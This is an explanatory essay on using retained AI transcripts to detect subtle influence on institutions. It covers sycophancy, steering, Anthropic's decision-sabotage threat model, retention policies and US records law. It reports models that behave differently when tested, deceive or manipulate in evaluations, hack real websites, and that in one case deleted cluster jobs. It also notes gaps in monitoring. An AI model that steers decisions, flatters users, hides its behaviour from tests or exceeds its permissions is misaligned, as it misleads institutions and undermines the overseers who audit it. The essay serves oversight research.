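# Retained AI transcripts as evidence of subtle influence on institutions

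## What subtle influence is and why transcripts might reveal it

A deployment transcript is the stored record of a real exchange between a person and an AI model. Ministries, courts, banks, hospitals and companies produce many of these transcripts because their staff use language models (programs trained on text to write text) to summarise files, draft letters and weigh options. A model may sometimes bias an institution's work even though no single answer looks wrong at the time. It is still an open question whether anyone can detect this bias later from the transcripts.

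A minimal transcript holds only the user's text and the model's output. A fuller one also holds what the model received but the user never saw: the hidden instructions that the institution or a software vendor placed before the conversation, the documents the system fetched, and the results of any tools the model called, such as a database search. If an answer omits a supplier's good delivery record, a reader cannot tell from a minimal transcript whether the model left it out or the search never returned it.

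The provider is the company that makes or serves the model, and the institution is the body whose staff use it. An overseer is anyone entitled to examine the records, such as an internal auditor, a regulator, a court, a legislature, or the provider's own safety staff.

Subtle influence is a systematic effect of a model on beliefs or decisions that isn't obvious from any single output. One form is sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. For example, a hospital manager who has already decided to close a ward might ask an assistant to check the business case, and the assistant might praise the plan and correct some wording but pass over an error in the patient forecast. A second form is persuasion, which is changing a user's view by argument, selection of facts or rhetoric. A bank's credit officer who intends to refuse a loan might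 approve it after reading a factually accurate summary that opens with the firm's growth and leaves the missed payments to the last line. A third form is steering, which is consistently favouring one outcome across many answers, whether by design, by accident of training or by tampering. For example, the research notes on bail that a model writes for a court's clerks might cite decisions in favour of detention a little more often than the case law warrants.

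Sycophancy and steering overlap in practice, but their effects accumulate differently. Sycophancy follows each user's views, so in an office whose members disagree it pushes in many directions and does harm mostly by leaving errors uncorrected. Steering pushes in the same direction whoever is asking. A careful reader might catch the flattery in the hospital manager's transcript but would find nothing in a single bail note.

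### A ministry with one assistant

A hypothetical procurement ministry buys vehicles, software and medical supplies for the rest of a government. Its 400 officials all use one AI assistant to compare bids and draft advice for the people who sign the contracts. The assistant may slightly favour one supplier.

Suppose each of the 400 officials asks the assistant once a week to compare this supplier with a rival whose bid is equally good. Over fifty working weeks, that makes 20,000 comparisons. An even-handed assistant would recommend the supplier in about 10,000 of them, while one that favours it 53 times in 100 would do so in about 10,600. The average official would see the supplier recommended 26 or 27 times in the year instead of 25, a difference nobody would notice. If the officials worked without the assistant, their different prejudices would partly cancel out, but the assistant's bias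 doesn't, because it is the same for every official.

A model may favour a supplier without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on one of its Claude models, lists "accidental misgeneralization from biased or unbalanced data" among the possible sources of misbehaviour. Each training example may look harmless when the problem is in the data as a whole. A vendor might also have written the preference into the hidden instructions, or an outsider might have planted it. Or the supplier might deserve it. The preference is a fault only if the bids do not justify it, so an auditor needs the bids as well as the advice.

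### Before, during and after

Testing before release means running the model on prepared inputs and grading the answers. These tests can be strict, since a tester can hold everything constant except the supplier's name. But testers have to guess at the situation, because they rarely have the ministry's hidden instructions, its files or a record of how its officials ask questions. A model may also behave differently when the input looks like a test. This was the primary disagreement that the evaluation group METR had with the company's evidence in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR argued that if a model can recognise artificial scenarios, good behaviour in them is weaker evidence than it seems. It added that it would have been less confident in its favourable conclusion if the model had not already spent weeks in public use without a major incident. METR was therefore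 using real use as evidence, but this evidence was coarse, since a lean of three points in a hundred produces no incident.

Real-time blocking puts a classifier, a model that assigns a label or severity score to a text, between the AI model and the user. In October 2024, on the page for its Responsible Scaling Policy (the company's own safety rules), Anthropic described planned classifiers that update their score as the answer is generated, to keep delays short, and slower, more thorough ones that examine the output afterwards. A real-time classifier has only moments to score the text in front of it, and in the ministry's case it would let every answer through.

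Ex post oversight, which means checking conduct after it has happened, comes too late to prevent the first bad contract. But it gives reviewers a year of advice to real officials about real bids, and time to compare one piece with another. Providers already use this argument in computer security. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, a hacking campaign may consist of requests that each look harmless, and Anthropic reported that it had caught several attacks through compromised customer accounts only by looking across many requests. The ministry's problem is similar, except that the requests come from 400 honest people.

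Two incidents in that August report show how much depends on the record. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons requests were off for the contractors who supply human feedback on its models, affecting roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they would have flagged. Anthropic still had transcripts and later ran a classifier over them. The classifier flagged 62, excluding those from people deliberately probing the filters, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. In the other incident, an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with little supervision, deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because nobody had logged use of the system by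 the employee involved.

The clean result for the 133 million exchanges deserves some caution. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, quoted Anthropic's own conclusion that the gap implies "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". There was at least one other such issue. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi highlighted an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic learned of this only through a large retrospective review prompted by events at its competitor OpenAI.

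Stored transcripts can also be used for experiments. After Claude Mythos 5 took offensive actions on the real internet during a cybersecurity exercise, Anthropic altered the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real and ran the model on it again. The model still took offensive actions. Rerunning a logged request with one thing changed, to see what the model would otherwise have produced, is called counterfactual replay. An auditor at the ministry would want to replay the request with the suppliers' names swapped.

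None of these cases is subtle, though. Reviewers know roughly what a request for help with a pathogen looks like, and somebody notices when jobs vanish from a cluster. A slightly generous paragraph about a supplier has no such obvious sign, and existing monitoring isn't set up to detect one. Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use skips any step without a tool call, on the theory that such a step cannot be dangerous. thezvi objected that an attempt to persuade the user would then presumably go unexamined. The ministry's officials mostly get plain-text advice from their assistant, with no tool calls.

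### Why developers take government use seriously

Anthropic's pilot risk report of October 2025 listed "Decision Sabotage within Major Governments" as the ninth of its pathways to catastrophic harm (Anthropic 2025). Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, gives the reasoning at more length. Decision sabotage, as Anthropic defines it, requires a model that has the opportunity to significantly shape the information and ideas that reach important decision-makers. The model uses that opportunity to influence government actions in ways that give it more freedom to act or serve "its other idiosyncratic interests". Anthropic judged the overall risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". It thought governments account for a large majority of the risk that does not come from the use of models inside AI companies.

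To succeed, a model would have to select what it shows decision-makers and their advisers across many interactions, without being obvious enough to raise concern. Anthropic therefore rated the pathway high in frequency and moderate in complexity. The high frequency reassures Anthropic, since a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances could not influence decisions this way. It is also a good reason to keep transcripts, because repeated small acts leave many traces that can be found if someone stores and reviews the records.

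Anthropic rated monitoring a weak mitigating factor on this pathway because it is far less able to monitor its models at third parties than internally. It still thought the institutions themselves had a fairly good chance of detecting steps towards catastrophe, through the model's visible reasoning or through "clumsy or inexplicable recommendations". But a recommendation that tips a close contest between two good bids is neither clumsy nor inexplicable.

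The case depends instead on propensity. Anthropic rated the lack of any consistent tendency to sabotage decisions a strong mitigating factor and found it "largely sufficient to rule out risk". Much of the evidence comes from general tests of the model. For government settings, the company relied on "a few very lightweight assessments" within an automated audit. It also made an exception for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an adversary plants in a model and that appear only in certain contexts. Anthropic had seen no successful attack of this kind and thought one unlikely, but admitted that its "limited visibility into government use" makes realistic testing harder. The remaining mitigating factor, which it rated moderate, is that use is restricted, because governments, especially legislatures, adopt new technology cautiously and AI models did not have a public reputation for high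 reliability.

The evidence for the claim about propensity is mixed. METR mostly agreed that the government pathway contributes little catastrophic risk, but found significant issues in the analysis behind it. Some test results also count against the claim. Axios reported in *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) that Opus 4.6 appeared more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive other participants in certain test environments when prompted to pursue a narrow objective single-mindedly. That behavior falls short of a persistent goal of misleading ministers. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno argued that it remains unproven whether models can develop stable objectives that make undermining human control a lasting goal rather than a strategy that depends on context.

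Restricted use is weaker support for the assessment, because use can change even when the model doesn't. Anthropic wrote that its assessment would come into doubt if there were credible evidence that a major government where Claude is in use relied on any language model heavily enough for it to sway high-stakes decisions. This is a sensible condition for reconsidering the assessment, but Anthropic would have to notice when it is met, and the company has limited visibility into government use.

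Later documents do little to fix this. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*, the first to cover the company's activities as a whole, kept the government pathway. The April update on Claude Mythos Preview left it out because Anthropic had released that model only to a small set of customers. The August 2026 *Risk Report* restored the pathway under the name "undermining decisions within major governments" and raised Anthropic's overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

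Anthropic later attributed the higher rating to increased uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the rating is not a warning about governments. In the August report, the company held that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Its reasoning about governments hardly changed. Anthropic expects to catch a misbehaving model inside the company because the model would probably have to try many times, and some of those attempts would occur in monitored traffic. For outside customers, it instead repeats February's point about restricted use, arguing that their use is likely to be smaller in volume and more conservative. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended its offline monitoring to most other agentic use of its frontier models, but only to internal use.

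The August threat model also excludes honest mistakes. A preference for one supplier that came from unbalanced training data could well count as an honest mistake, and even a deliberate preference would seldom lead to catastrophe. Anthropic's ratings therefore cover a narrower and more alarming set of risks than the ministry faces, so an overseer there cannot rely on them to assess its risks.

An overseer who suspects the assistant faces four questions. The first is whether anyone recorded the advice, along with the bids and the hidden instructions behind it. The provider will have no record if the ministry signed up for zero data retention, under which it stores nothing once it has returned the answer. The second is whether anyone can find a lean of three points in a hundred in the records. The third is whether the lean changed a decision, since officials can ignore advice, and a shift of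 opinion in an experiment does not show that real contracts would change. The fourth is whether the benefits of keeping all those records, with everything they contain about bidders and officials, outweighed the drawbacks.

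## What is recorded, who holds it and for how long

Suppose an official at the procurement ministry asks the assistant to compare two bids for 200 ambulances. The question and the answer may pass through computers run by the ministry, a cloud company and the provider. Each organisation can keep a copy, but no copy has everything an auditor would want.

### One request and its copies

The official types into software that the ministry runs or rents. Before anything reaches the model, this software adds the hidden instructions, searches the ministry's files and attaches passages that look relevant, perhaps four pages from each bid and an old delivery report. The ministry can log all of this, along with the official's name and a list of the files the search did not select. If someone set up the log to save all of it, the ministry's copy can be the fullest of the three. If the ministry saves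 only the chat as the official saw it, it has a minimal transcript. Even a full log lacks some of what happens inside the provider's systems, such as the scores that safety classifiers gave the exchange. It often lacks the model's full reasoning too, since providers tend to return only a summary.

The bundle may then go to a cloud host, a company that rents out computing power and offers other companies' models on it. The contract determines who is responsible for the data there. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic is the data processor (the company that handles data on a customer's behalf) for requests sent directly to it or through Microsoft's Foundry service. On Amazon's Bedrock service and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company is the data processor. An auditor who wants a record of a Bedrock request may therefore need to ask Amazon rather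 than Anthropic. The host's copy can include everything the ministry's software sent and the model returned, but not the files the search missed or what the official did next.

The provider can keep the same text, plus its classifiers' scores and the exact version of the model. It usually knows the ministry only as an account and can't tell one official from another. It also can't tell whether the pages from the two bids were a fair selection. But unlike the ministry, it can compare the ministry's traffic with that of thousands of other customers.

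When a model uses tools, third parties can also retain some of the data. Anthropic warns its customers that when the model fetches a web page, the site's publisher may keep a record of the request. OpenAI tells developers that data sent to outside tool servers is subject to those servers' own retention policies.

The official cuts two paragraphs from the answer, changes "slightly stronger" to "stronger" and pastes the rest into a memo for the person who signs the contract. The memo goes into the ministry's document system. Nothing connects the memo to the request that produced it unless someone has linked that system to the assistant's log.

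### What an auditor needs to reconstruct an answer

To work out months later why the assistant preferred one ambulance supplier, an auditor needs more than the question and the answer:

- The model version. A product name can cover several versions, and the auditor needs the exact one to rerun the request. Even then, a rerun is possible only while the provider still offers that version.
- The hidden instructions, word for word, as they stood that day. A software vendor could add a line preferring "established suppliers" in March and remove it in April.
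- The retrieved documents, as copies or numbered versions. A link leads to the file as it is now, which may have changed since.
- The tool results. A database query about late deliveries in March might return something different in December.
- The sampling settings. A model picks each piece of text by a weighted draw among candidates, and these settings control how often it picks the less likely ones. Two runs of the same request can therefore give different answers, so an auditor has to rerun it many times and compare proportions.
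- The user's edits. Without them, the auditor cannot separate the assistant's preference from the official's.

In long conversations, the software may trim what the model receives. Anthropic offers developers a context-editing feature that clears old tool results as a conversation goes on. An official could still see the delivery report in the chat window after the software had stopped sending it to the model. The log therefore has to record each request as the software sent it.

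A hypothetical example shows how easily an institution can lose these details. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a retail bank that deploys BankGPT, an assistant that answers customers' mortgage questions while human loan officers keep formal authority over lending. After a risk committee approves the model and the data, the bank's engineers train a provider's model further on old customer service transcripts and the bank's mortgage policies. They write prompt templates, choose settings for the length and variety of answers, and connect the assistant to a catalogue of current rates. They then release it through a feature flag, a switch that turns software on for selected customers.

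Months later, a customer who followed BankGPT's guidance complains after the bank's underwriters find the recommended mortgage unsuitable for the customer's income and risk profile. To investigate, the bank has to establish which version was answering in that channel, which templates and settings were active, who approved them and whether anyone made an emergency change. Ojewale and colleagues argue that in many current deployments this information is spread over experiment trackers, configuration files, software logs and email threads, which makes it hard to put together a timeline.

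The proposed audit trail is a tamper-evident, chronological record of technical changes and the decisions that authorised them, including model versions, approvals and waivers. This would help the ministry too, because an auditor who finds that the assistant's preference began in the second week of March could look up what changed that week and who allowed it. But the trail mainly records the system's history. The bank could use it to identify the version of BankGPT that advised the customer, but would still need the transcripts to learn whether the assistant had steered other customers towards the same mortgage. The bank's investigation also begins with a complaint, and officials who receive slightly slanted advice have no reason to complain.

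In the same paper's hospital example, patients' follow-up care is delayed after doctors use an assistant to draft their notes, and investigators want to know how often the doctors accepted its suggestions with minimal changes. The hospital can tell them only if it kept both the assistant's draft and the doctor's final note.

### Making tampering visible

An institution that holds its own log could rewrite it. A hash chain is a common way to make such changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short string, its fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even a comma gives a completely different one. With a sound function, nobody can feasibly construct a second text that matches an existing fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry after the first includes the previous entry's fingerprint, and its own fingerprint is computed from that fingerprint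 and its text. If h is the hash function, T the text of an entry and F its fingerprint, then F₁ = h(T₁), F₂ = h(F₁ + T₂) and F₃ = h(F₂ + T₃), where + means joining two strings.

Here is a chain of three entries, with invented fingerprints cut to four characters:

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Official asks for a comparison of suppliers A and B | none | 7c1e |
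| 2 | Assistant recommends A | 7c1e | a409 |
| 3 | Official sends a memo recommending A | a409 | 03bd |

If someone changes entry 2 to "Assistant recommends B", its fingerprint changes from a409 to, say, 5f72. Entry 3 still contains a409, so the mismatch exposes the change. If someone deletes entry 2, entry 3 comes directly after entry 1, whose fingerprint is 7c1e and doesn't match the a409 in entry 3.

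A person who controls the whole log can get around this by changing entry 2 and recalculating every later fingerprint. Removing entry 3 is even easier, because no later entry refers to it. The usual defence is to send the newest fingerprint to an outsider at regular intervals. If the national audit office had received the fingerprint 03bd on the day of the memo, it would notice if the ministry later presented a chain without it. But no chain can reveal an exchange that the software never logged, or prove that what it logged was true.

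If each link in the chain covers a fingerprint of the text instead of the text itself, the ministry can lawfully delete the text when its retention period ends and still keep the chain. Anyone who still has a copy can then check it against the old fingerprint. The ministry should add a random string to each text before hashing, because otherwise someone could guess a short answer such as "Approve" and confirm the guess by calculating its fingerprint.

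### The 2026 dispute over retention

Anthropic's zero data retention agreements have exceptions for legal duties and for content that the company's safety systems flag. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic overrode these agreements for its most capable models, which it calls Mythos-class. These included Claude Mythos 5, available only to approved partners, and Claude Fable 5, a generally available version of the same underlying model with extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* required 30-day storage of prompts and outputs on every platform that offered these models. The change affected only organisations with zero data retention, since Anthropic already kept the data of consumers and other business users. The previous terms still applied to older models.

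Anthropic's reason for storing text was that "some attacks only become visible across multiple requests". In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. Anthropic's classifiers had to analyse stored text together to find such attacks, as well as larger espionage or data extortion campaigns.

Under the June terms, Anthropic's employees could read a conversation only if the company's systems flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers would read it, using tools that blocked copying, export and download. A tamper-proof log, which the reviewers could not suppress, recorded every access. The log protects customers against curious or careless staff, but it doesn't show that the transcripts are complete. Anthropic would delete the data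 automatically after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep it. A US court imposed such a requirement on ChatGPT logs in 2025.

Anthropic later loosened some of this wording. The retitled article, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, allows human review when data is flagged for "potential harm", without the word "serious", and gives such a flag as only one example of when review can happen. The company can also keep flagged data beyond 30 days whether or not there is an investigation. The promise about tools that block copying is gone, but the approved reviewers and the tamper-proof log remain. These changes may be only editorial, but they show that a customer cannot treat a help page as a fixed contract.

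Many customers objected. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data violated privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. That overstates the legal obstacle, since the GDPR allows vendors to store data under certain conditions. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* described more practical objections, such as having to notify every client and update contracts when adding another trusted data vendor. Many customers also operate under strict rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. They accepted that a person should check the alerts, but wanted one of their own employees to do it.

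OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. It also criticised, without naming anyone, recent releases that required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) made the comparison with Anthropic explicit. In OpenAI's design, the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests. When they find a risk, OpenAI receives only its category and severity, while the customer receives the full alert and can investigate it. Customers can choose to share the text if they appeal against a decision. The exception is suspected images of child sexual abuse,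 which OpenAI keeps for human review.

In its developer documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to exclude specific customers from zero data retention on particular models, after written notice. It may then store those customers' content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, which human reviewers cannot access unless the law requires it. It can instead keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it, if it judges this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

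On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, with their own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers, including a group that the security chiefs of the largest US banks belong to. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic and send any flags to the customer, without review by Anthropic's staff. Wells Fargo said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that a regulated firm now has to staff the alert queue itself. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company for the storage.

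Anthropic had commercial reasons to revise the policy. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* noted that the company earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing for an expected stock market listing. The June policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use these models.

While building EFS, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention. It later added Fable 5.2, and its *Covered Models* limits the arrangement to customers' internal business applications, with possible extensions through certain products built on Claude. Real-time classifiers still check each of these customers' requests, but Anthropic has temporarily given up the stored data that it considered necessary in June.

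Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the public beta of EFS opened to eligible customers on 23 November. When the system flags a risk, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, and the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Pogorelec (2026) adds in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that a Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so investigators must find the text in the customer's own storage. The beta covered Anthropic's, Amazon's and Google's platforms, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. On Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data stays in its environment.

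Before these schemes, zero data retention left no record unless the customer kept its own log. The Stack reported that EFS requires customers to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, under the customers' own retention policies. OpenAI likewise requires customers who combine zero data retention with Private Safety Processing to set up storage that they control. Both companies can truthfully say they retain nothing, but the institution now holds a record that might not otherwise exist.

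### How long the copies last

By early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had these main retention periods:

| Record | Holder | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, standard terms | Anthropic or cloud host | At least 30 days |
| The same models under EFS with customer storage | Customer | Set by the customer |
| Earlier Claude models under zero data retention | No copy at Anthropic | None, unless flagged or legally required |
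| Content flagged by Anthropic's safety systems | Anthropic | Up to 2 years |
| Cowork and Claude Code sessions on users' own machines | Anthropic | 6 years by default |
| OpenAI abuse-monitoring logs, standard terms | OpenAI | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Conversations saved through OpenAI's Conversations interface | OpenAI | Until deleted |

If the ministry's officials compare bids in Cowork, Anthropic's application for office tasks, Anthropic stores transcripts of the sessions run on their machines for six years unless the ministry sets another period or has zero data retention in effect. In Anthropic's ordinary chat product, the institution chooses the period, but a user can delete a conversation sooner. If the ministry builds its own assistant on Anthropic's programming interface and uses a current model under standard terms, it can count on Anthropic to keep transcripts for only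 30 days. When an institution chooses a product, probably for reasons unrelated to auditing, it may therefore also determine how far back an auditor can look.

The two-year exception wouldn't help the ministry. Anthropic keeps text that long if its safety systems flag it, and there would be no reason to flag a polite comparison of ambulance bids.

### Monitoring for attackers

Both new schemes are mainly for detecting misuse by people. Anthropic listed attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs of stolen credentials. Both companies also want to catch misbehaving models. Pogorelec gave the example of an agent that exploits a software flaw to get into a database without its user's authority, and OpenAI mentioned a system that continues to act after being told to stop. These are visible actions that exceed an instruction, whereas an assistant that slightly favours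 one bid is still doing what its user asked.

The storage would suit an influence check well, but the classifiers look for other things. EFS already lets an automated system read many related requests and report a finding without exposing their text to Anthropic's staff. The ministry would need a similar system that groups comparisons of the same suppliers and counts the recommendations. Its reports should also go to people who can judge a bid, because a security team trained to find intruders may not know whether a comparison of ambulances is fair.

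Keeping transcripts for thirty days is long enough to catch many attacks but short for detecting a slight bias. In the ministry's case, thirty days would cover about 1,700 of the year's 20,000 comparisons. An even-handed assistant would recommend the supplier about 850 times, and one that favours it by three percentage points would do so about 900 times. Chance typically moves the count by about 20 in either direction (the standard deviation, √(1,700 × 0.5 × 0.5), is 20.6). A surplus of 50 is therefore suspicious, but an even-handed assistant would produce one that large for roughly one supplier in 150, and a large ministry may well have that many suppliers. Over the full year, the surplus would be 600 against a chance variation of about 70, which is hard to attribute to chance.

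Those figures apply if each of the 400 officials compares the same supplier with an equally good rival once a week. A single department of 40 officials would make about 170 comparisons in a month, with an expected surplus of five, which is less than ordinary chance variation.

A short retention period also prevents comparisons over time. Anthropic designated new Mythos-class models on 9 June, 31 August and 9 November. If the ministry switched to each one on its first day, an auditor who opened a 30-day store on 5 December would find almost nothing from before the latest switch, and couldn't tell whether the preference was new. Disputes about contracts take time to emerge. In the BankGPT example, the complaint arrived months after the bank had deployed the assistant, so a 30-day store might already have deleted the conversation that caused it.

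### Who could check for influence

When the customer holds the data, the institution's own auditors are best placed to examine it. They can keep the transcripts for a year or longer and compare them with the bids, memos and signed contracts. They can also rerun old requests with the suppliers' names swapped. However, under EFS, Anthropic refuses new jobs on its batch service, which processes large numbers of requests together, so the auditors would have to send thousands of reruns through the ordinary interface. They should also confirm early that the store contains every request in a form they can read. Anthropic designed the store for its own monitoring and calls its contents "Sealed Safety Data", so the ministry would be safer keeping a separate log with the fields an auditor needs.

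The provider could add an influence check to its automated monitoring if customers agreed. It knows the models best and could look for the same preference at many institutions, but it would be inspecting its own product and could not be relied on to report a slant it had introduced on purpose. The cloud companies that run the monitoring on their own platforms are somewhat more independent, though Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic.

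A regulator, a court or a legislature would be more independent but would have to obtain the records from each institution separately. Compared with storage at the provider, this would make it harder to detect a preference that is too weak to show up in one ministry but might be clear across twenty. The institutions could partly make up for this by running the same test on their own transcripts and sharing only the totals. The banks that helped to design EFS already have a joint body that could organise this.

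Any such check depends on the institution having kept an honest record, and its incentives to do so are mixed. If a ministry finds a slant in a year of its own procurement advice, every losing bidder could use that finding to challenge its decisions. Sending fingerprints of the log to an outsider would make it harder to alter afterwards, but the ministry could still choose a short retention period at the start, unless the law requires a longer one.

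## Laws that require institutions to keep AI records

The main guidance for US federal agencies on keeping AI records is the National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), a memo dated 21 August. The National Archives oversees federal record-keeping, and an agency may destroy a federal record only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. The Federal Records Act doesn't stop an agency from deleting anything else, so whether anyone can read a chat with an AI model later may depend heavily on whether it counts as a record.

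### When a chat becomes a federal record

Under the Act, a record is information in any format that an agency made or received in the course of public business. The agency must also have preserved it, or it must be "appropriate for preservation", as evidence of what the agency did or because the information itself has value. According to the National Archives and Records Administration, using an AI platform does not by itself create a record. The status of a prompt or an answer depends on factors such as whether the agency used it in official business, relied on it in making a decision, circulated it, integrated it into its systems or controlled it, and whether the agency has to keep it for business or legal reasons.

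In one of the memo's scenarios, an employee asks a model some preliminary questions for a white paper. She has turned on logging in case she wants to look back at the answers, but then changes the focus of the paper and never uses them. The chat is likely not a record. If she had saved the answers in the agency's files and used them in the paper, they probably would be records.

The memo is less clear about chats that only the vendor holds. Text that a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude passively retains is "not necessarily 'received' by an agency" unless someone downloads it or otherwise captures it in an agency system and uses it for official purposes. The memo's examples of likely records include prompts and outputs only if someone has saved them in an agency system. Suppose an official reads a recommendation in a browser window, signs a contract based on it and closes the window. The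 agency has relied on the text in making a decision, which counts towards treating it as a record, but nobody captured it. The agency itself has the main responsibility for deciding such cases, and it is more convenient for the agency to conclude that there was no record.

Qflow's *NARA's AI Records Guidance (AC 11.2026)*, a commentary from a company that sells records software, shows how easily readers can get this wrong. Qflow treats capturing the text as what creates the record, but also claims that text is a record if the answer to any one of four questions is yes, including whether the agency relied on it in making a decision. The official who closed the window would have created no record under the first reading, but would have created one under the second.

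Audit trails raise a similar problem. Some AI products let users log their own queries and results, and a log that an employee keeps only to refresh her memory is likely a personal file if she doesn't circulate it or use it to make decisions. An agency may also log everything its employees do on the platform, but storing that log doesn't make it a record. It becomes one if, for example, the security department extracts part of it to investigate an employee. By the same reasoning, a year of the ministry's log would probably become a record if an auditor extracted it to look for a slant, but the ministry could delete it before then.

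Even a chat that qualifies as a record may not be kept for long. An agency can destroy a transitory record, which it needs for less than 180 days and not to meet financial or legal obligations, once it no longer needs it. It can destroy an intermediary record, which someone uses to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. For other material, the retention period usually depends on what the model produced, so an email that a model drafted follows the rules for emails.

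### The ministry as a US agency

If the procurement ministry were a US agency, its 20,000 yearly comparisons of the supplier and its rival would fare roughly as follows:

| What happened to the transcript | Likely status | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| The official read the answer and did nothing with it | Not a record | Survives only if the agency chose to keep it |
| The official used the answer in a memo and left the chat where it was | No record, or an intermediary one | The memo survives, but the chat may not |
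| The official saved the chat as part of the contract file | Record | Survives with the file |
| The agency logged the chat automatically and nobody used the log | Not a record | Depends on the log's settings |
| Investigators extracted the chat from the log | Record | Survives with the case file |

Federal agencies generally keep contract files for six years after the final payment, so a chat in such a file would be kept for well over two years. But an overseer would most want to see the chats in the second row, because in those an official used the assistant's advice. The agency must keep the official's memo but may destroy the conversation behind it. If it does, an auditor could see that the ministry preferred the supplier, but not whether that preference began with the official or the assistant.

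The chats that officials do file would also be an unrepresentative sample. Officials have more reason to file a chat that supports the decision they made, and the supplier may win more often for reasons unrelated to the assistant. Suppose the assistant favours neither company and recommends each 10,000 times. If officials file 6% of the chats that favour the supplier and 4% of those that favour the rival, the files will contain 600 chats favouring the supplier and 400 favouring the rival. The assistant would appear to recommend the supplier 60% of the time, a much larger lean than the one the ministry worries about.

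A complete automatic log would avoid this problem, and the National Archives allows agencies to keep one but doesn't require it. Litigation offers some further protection because, as Qflow rightly warns agencies, a chat can be evidence even if it isn't a federal record. The memo doesn't cover the rules on evidence in lawsuits. A losing bidder's lawyers could demand that the ministry preserve its transcripts, but only those that still exist when the dispute begins.

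### Whether the public should see the prompts

In *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, published by the legal site Just Security, Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) object that agencies effectively insulate their decision-making from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI interactions. The ministry, for example, could leave its chats with the vendor, discourage downloads and delete its automatic log every week. It would then have few AI records to give Congress and might not have broken any rule in the memo.

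One reply is that officials have always consulted people by telephone or in a corridor without keeping a transcript, and the Federal Records Act requires agencies to document the substantive decisions that result. That works fairly well for a conversation between two officials, because an investigator can question both of them later. An investigator can't question an assistant in the same way, and the provider may have withdrawn that version by then. The official may not have noticed that the assistant left something out. For subtle influence, the objection seems to me stronger than the reply.

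Open-records advocates want disclosure as well as retention. The media lawyer Steve Zansberg sets out their case in the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026). A chatbot's answer depends on the prompt, the training data and the program that processes them, and Zansberg argues that the public is entitled to know all three, just as it is entitled to know which people helped to form a policy. His claim about prompts is more practical than his claim about training data. An agency that rents a commercial model doesn't have that data, so a records request to the agency is unlikely to produce it.

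Zansberg would have courts treat chats as they treated emails and text messages. A court first asks whether the material is a public record. If it is, the government has to show that an exemption applies. As of September 2026, no court had published a decision on officials' conversations with chatbots. The Texas Department of Transportation released many chats, but the federal housing department refused a request for the prompts and answers it had used to develop policy, citing the privilege that protects internal deliberation. Colorado Springs withheld its mayor's chats on similar grounds. Zansberg also expects poor retention and high costs to shape future disputes, according to a summary of the article on Reason.

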